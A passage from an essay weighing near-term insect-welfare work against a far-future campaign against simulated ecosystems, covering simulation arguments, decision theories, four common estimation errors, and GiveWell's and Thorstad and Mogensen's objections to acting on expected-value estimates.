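- One simulation among many adds little, like a single response to a survey of 5,000 people.
- The simulators' values may be opposed to ours, in which case we might not want to help them.

The survey reply is convincing under CDT but not under EDT or FDT. If all the copies choose alike, a donor's decision determines thousands of the responses at once. The reply about not knowing how to act is better, although it is weaker for this pair. Unlike laying gravel, a campaign against simulating ecosystems carries a message that simulators might notice, especially if people in many simulations arrive at it independently. Still, simulators who already run detailed ecosystems have probably heard the objection, so we would add only a little to L.

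### Four common errors

One likely error is using the median of F instead of its mean. If F has a 0.05% chance of being 2 × 10^-3 and is otherwise 10^-20, a donor who decides for all her copies gets the correct central ratio of 1,000 from the mean, but 10^17 from the median. She can check her estimate of F by doubling the probability of the high value. If the estimate doesn't double, she hasn't used the mean.

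A donor can get the wrong ratio by changing units midway. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, 88,000 flies count as much as 880 humans. A donor who enters 88,000 for the lawn but measures the far future in human lives makes gravel look 100 times better than it is, and gets a ratio of 10 instead of 1,000. The donor can catch this mistake by repeating the whole calculation in fly units, because a correct ratio would stay the same. People make similar errors when they estimate F as a share of computing or of people and then use it as a share of experience.

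One likely error is to count simulations for only one option. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that digital minds have experiences may reduce the value of gravel on simulated Earths but forget to do the same for the campaign, which is also for digital insects. Her ratio is then 10,000 instead of 1,000. If she lowers the chance to one in a million, the mistaken ratio rises to 10^9, while the correct one barely changes. Another donor may multiply near-term help by the number of copies and also multiply far-future work by the chance of being real. She can find this error by comparing her ratios under EDT and CDT, which should match but are 10^-21 and 1,000.

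One likely error is letting a single speculative scenario decide the comparison. Tomasik imagines that fundamental physics might involve suffering, and that someone could permanently change how much. Suppose the campaign has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to this, with 10^40 times the usual stakes. L/S then rises from 1,000 to 10^34. He also imagines simulators with unlimited computing power who run every possible history of our universe. If we include that scenario instead, with the same probability and 10^40 times as many copies, L/S falls to 10^-28. Removing a scenario and recalculating shows how much the ratio depends on it. If the ratio changes by 30 orders of magnitude, it is worth looking for an equally speculative scenario on the other side.

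One could accuse the simulation argument itself of this last error. Tomasik answers that advanced civilisations are reasonably likely to run many simulations of people on Earth. That is a fair distinction if the probability is 10%, but less convincing as the probability falls.

### Whether to act on the answer

Tomasik favours a mix of near-term work, far-future work and research on questions like this one, rather than simply following his own estimate. He adds that someone who only maximises expected value might do mostly far-future work. The calculation alone doesn't support a mix, because if one donor's money is too little to change L/S, every dollar should go to the better intervention.

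His reasons for the mix are partly personal. In the Reducing Suffering essay that compares the two kinds of charity, he says he feels he needs to give at least about 40% of his resources to near-term efforts. He describes himself as having two utility functions. Under one, he is willing to maximise expected value, and under the other, he can't ignore torture-level suffering that he could prevent now. He would rather admit to the second than talk himself into believing that near-term work has the higher expected value. This seems more honest than adjusting D until the preferred charity comes out ahead, but it gives no guidance to donors who don't share the feeling.

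The case for research is easier to test. Suppose near-term help is worth 1 and far-future work is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 10. Without research, a donor chooses far-future work and expects 5.05. If she could learn its true value first, she would expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5, so she should spend at most about 8% of her budget on research. She gains little because she would already choose far-future work, which is the right choice when the difference between the options is largest. Research looks much better if its results can guide many other donors.

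Some people think nobody should act on estimates like these. GiveWell (2011) argues that any method that relies only on rough estimates of expected value is flawed because it ignores how well grounded each estimate is, and recommends combining the estimate with prior expectations. For example, suppose a donor's prior is that two charities usually differ by no more than a factor of ten or so (a standard deviation of one order of magnitude around a ratio of 1). Her calculation gives a ratio of 1,000, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale, the calculation gets a tenth of the weight. Her median estimate then falls from 1,000 to about 2 (10^0.3), and her mean estimate is about 20.

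Most of this reduction comes from the prior, and a defender of far-future work would dispute it. We may learn little from ordinary charities about charities that try to influence 10^30 times as much experience. GiveWell also recommends examining charities from many angles when information is poor, and looking for ways to test their claims. This advice favours gravel, because people can count insects on a lawn but cannot observe simulations that nobody has run yet.

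Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) object in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that expected value makes choices depend on differences in probability that people cannot detect. For example, if getting up early has a 10^-16 chance of preventing a catastrophe and getting up late has a 10^-14 chance, you should presumably get up late. Ignoring very small probabilities does not help, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold should be or which long-term effects fall below it. Our central comparison has the same weakness, because it depends on whether $10,000 prevents 10^-17 or 10^-20 of far-future suffering.

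They propose that people use heuristics, simple procedures that ignore much of the information about long-term effects. They are mainly concerned with everyday decisions, and they accept that large decisions about the long-term future should be difficult. A donor's choice between these two interventions falls somewhere in between, and heuristics may not settle it either. "Prefer work whose results you can check" favours the gravel, while "prefer causes that others neglect" may favour the campaign, and she would still need a reason to trust one rule over the other.
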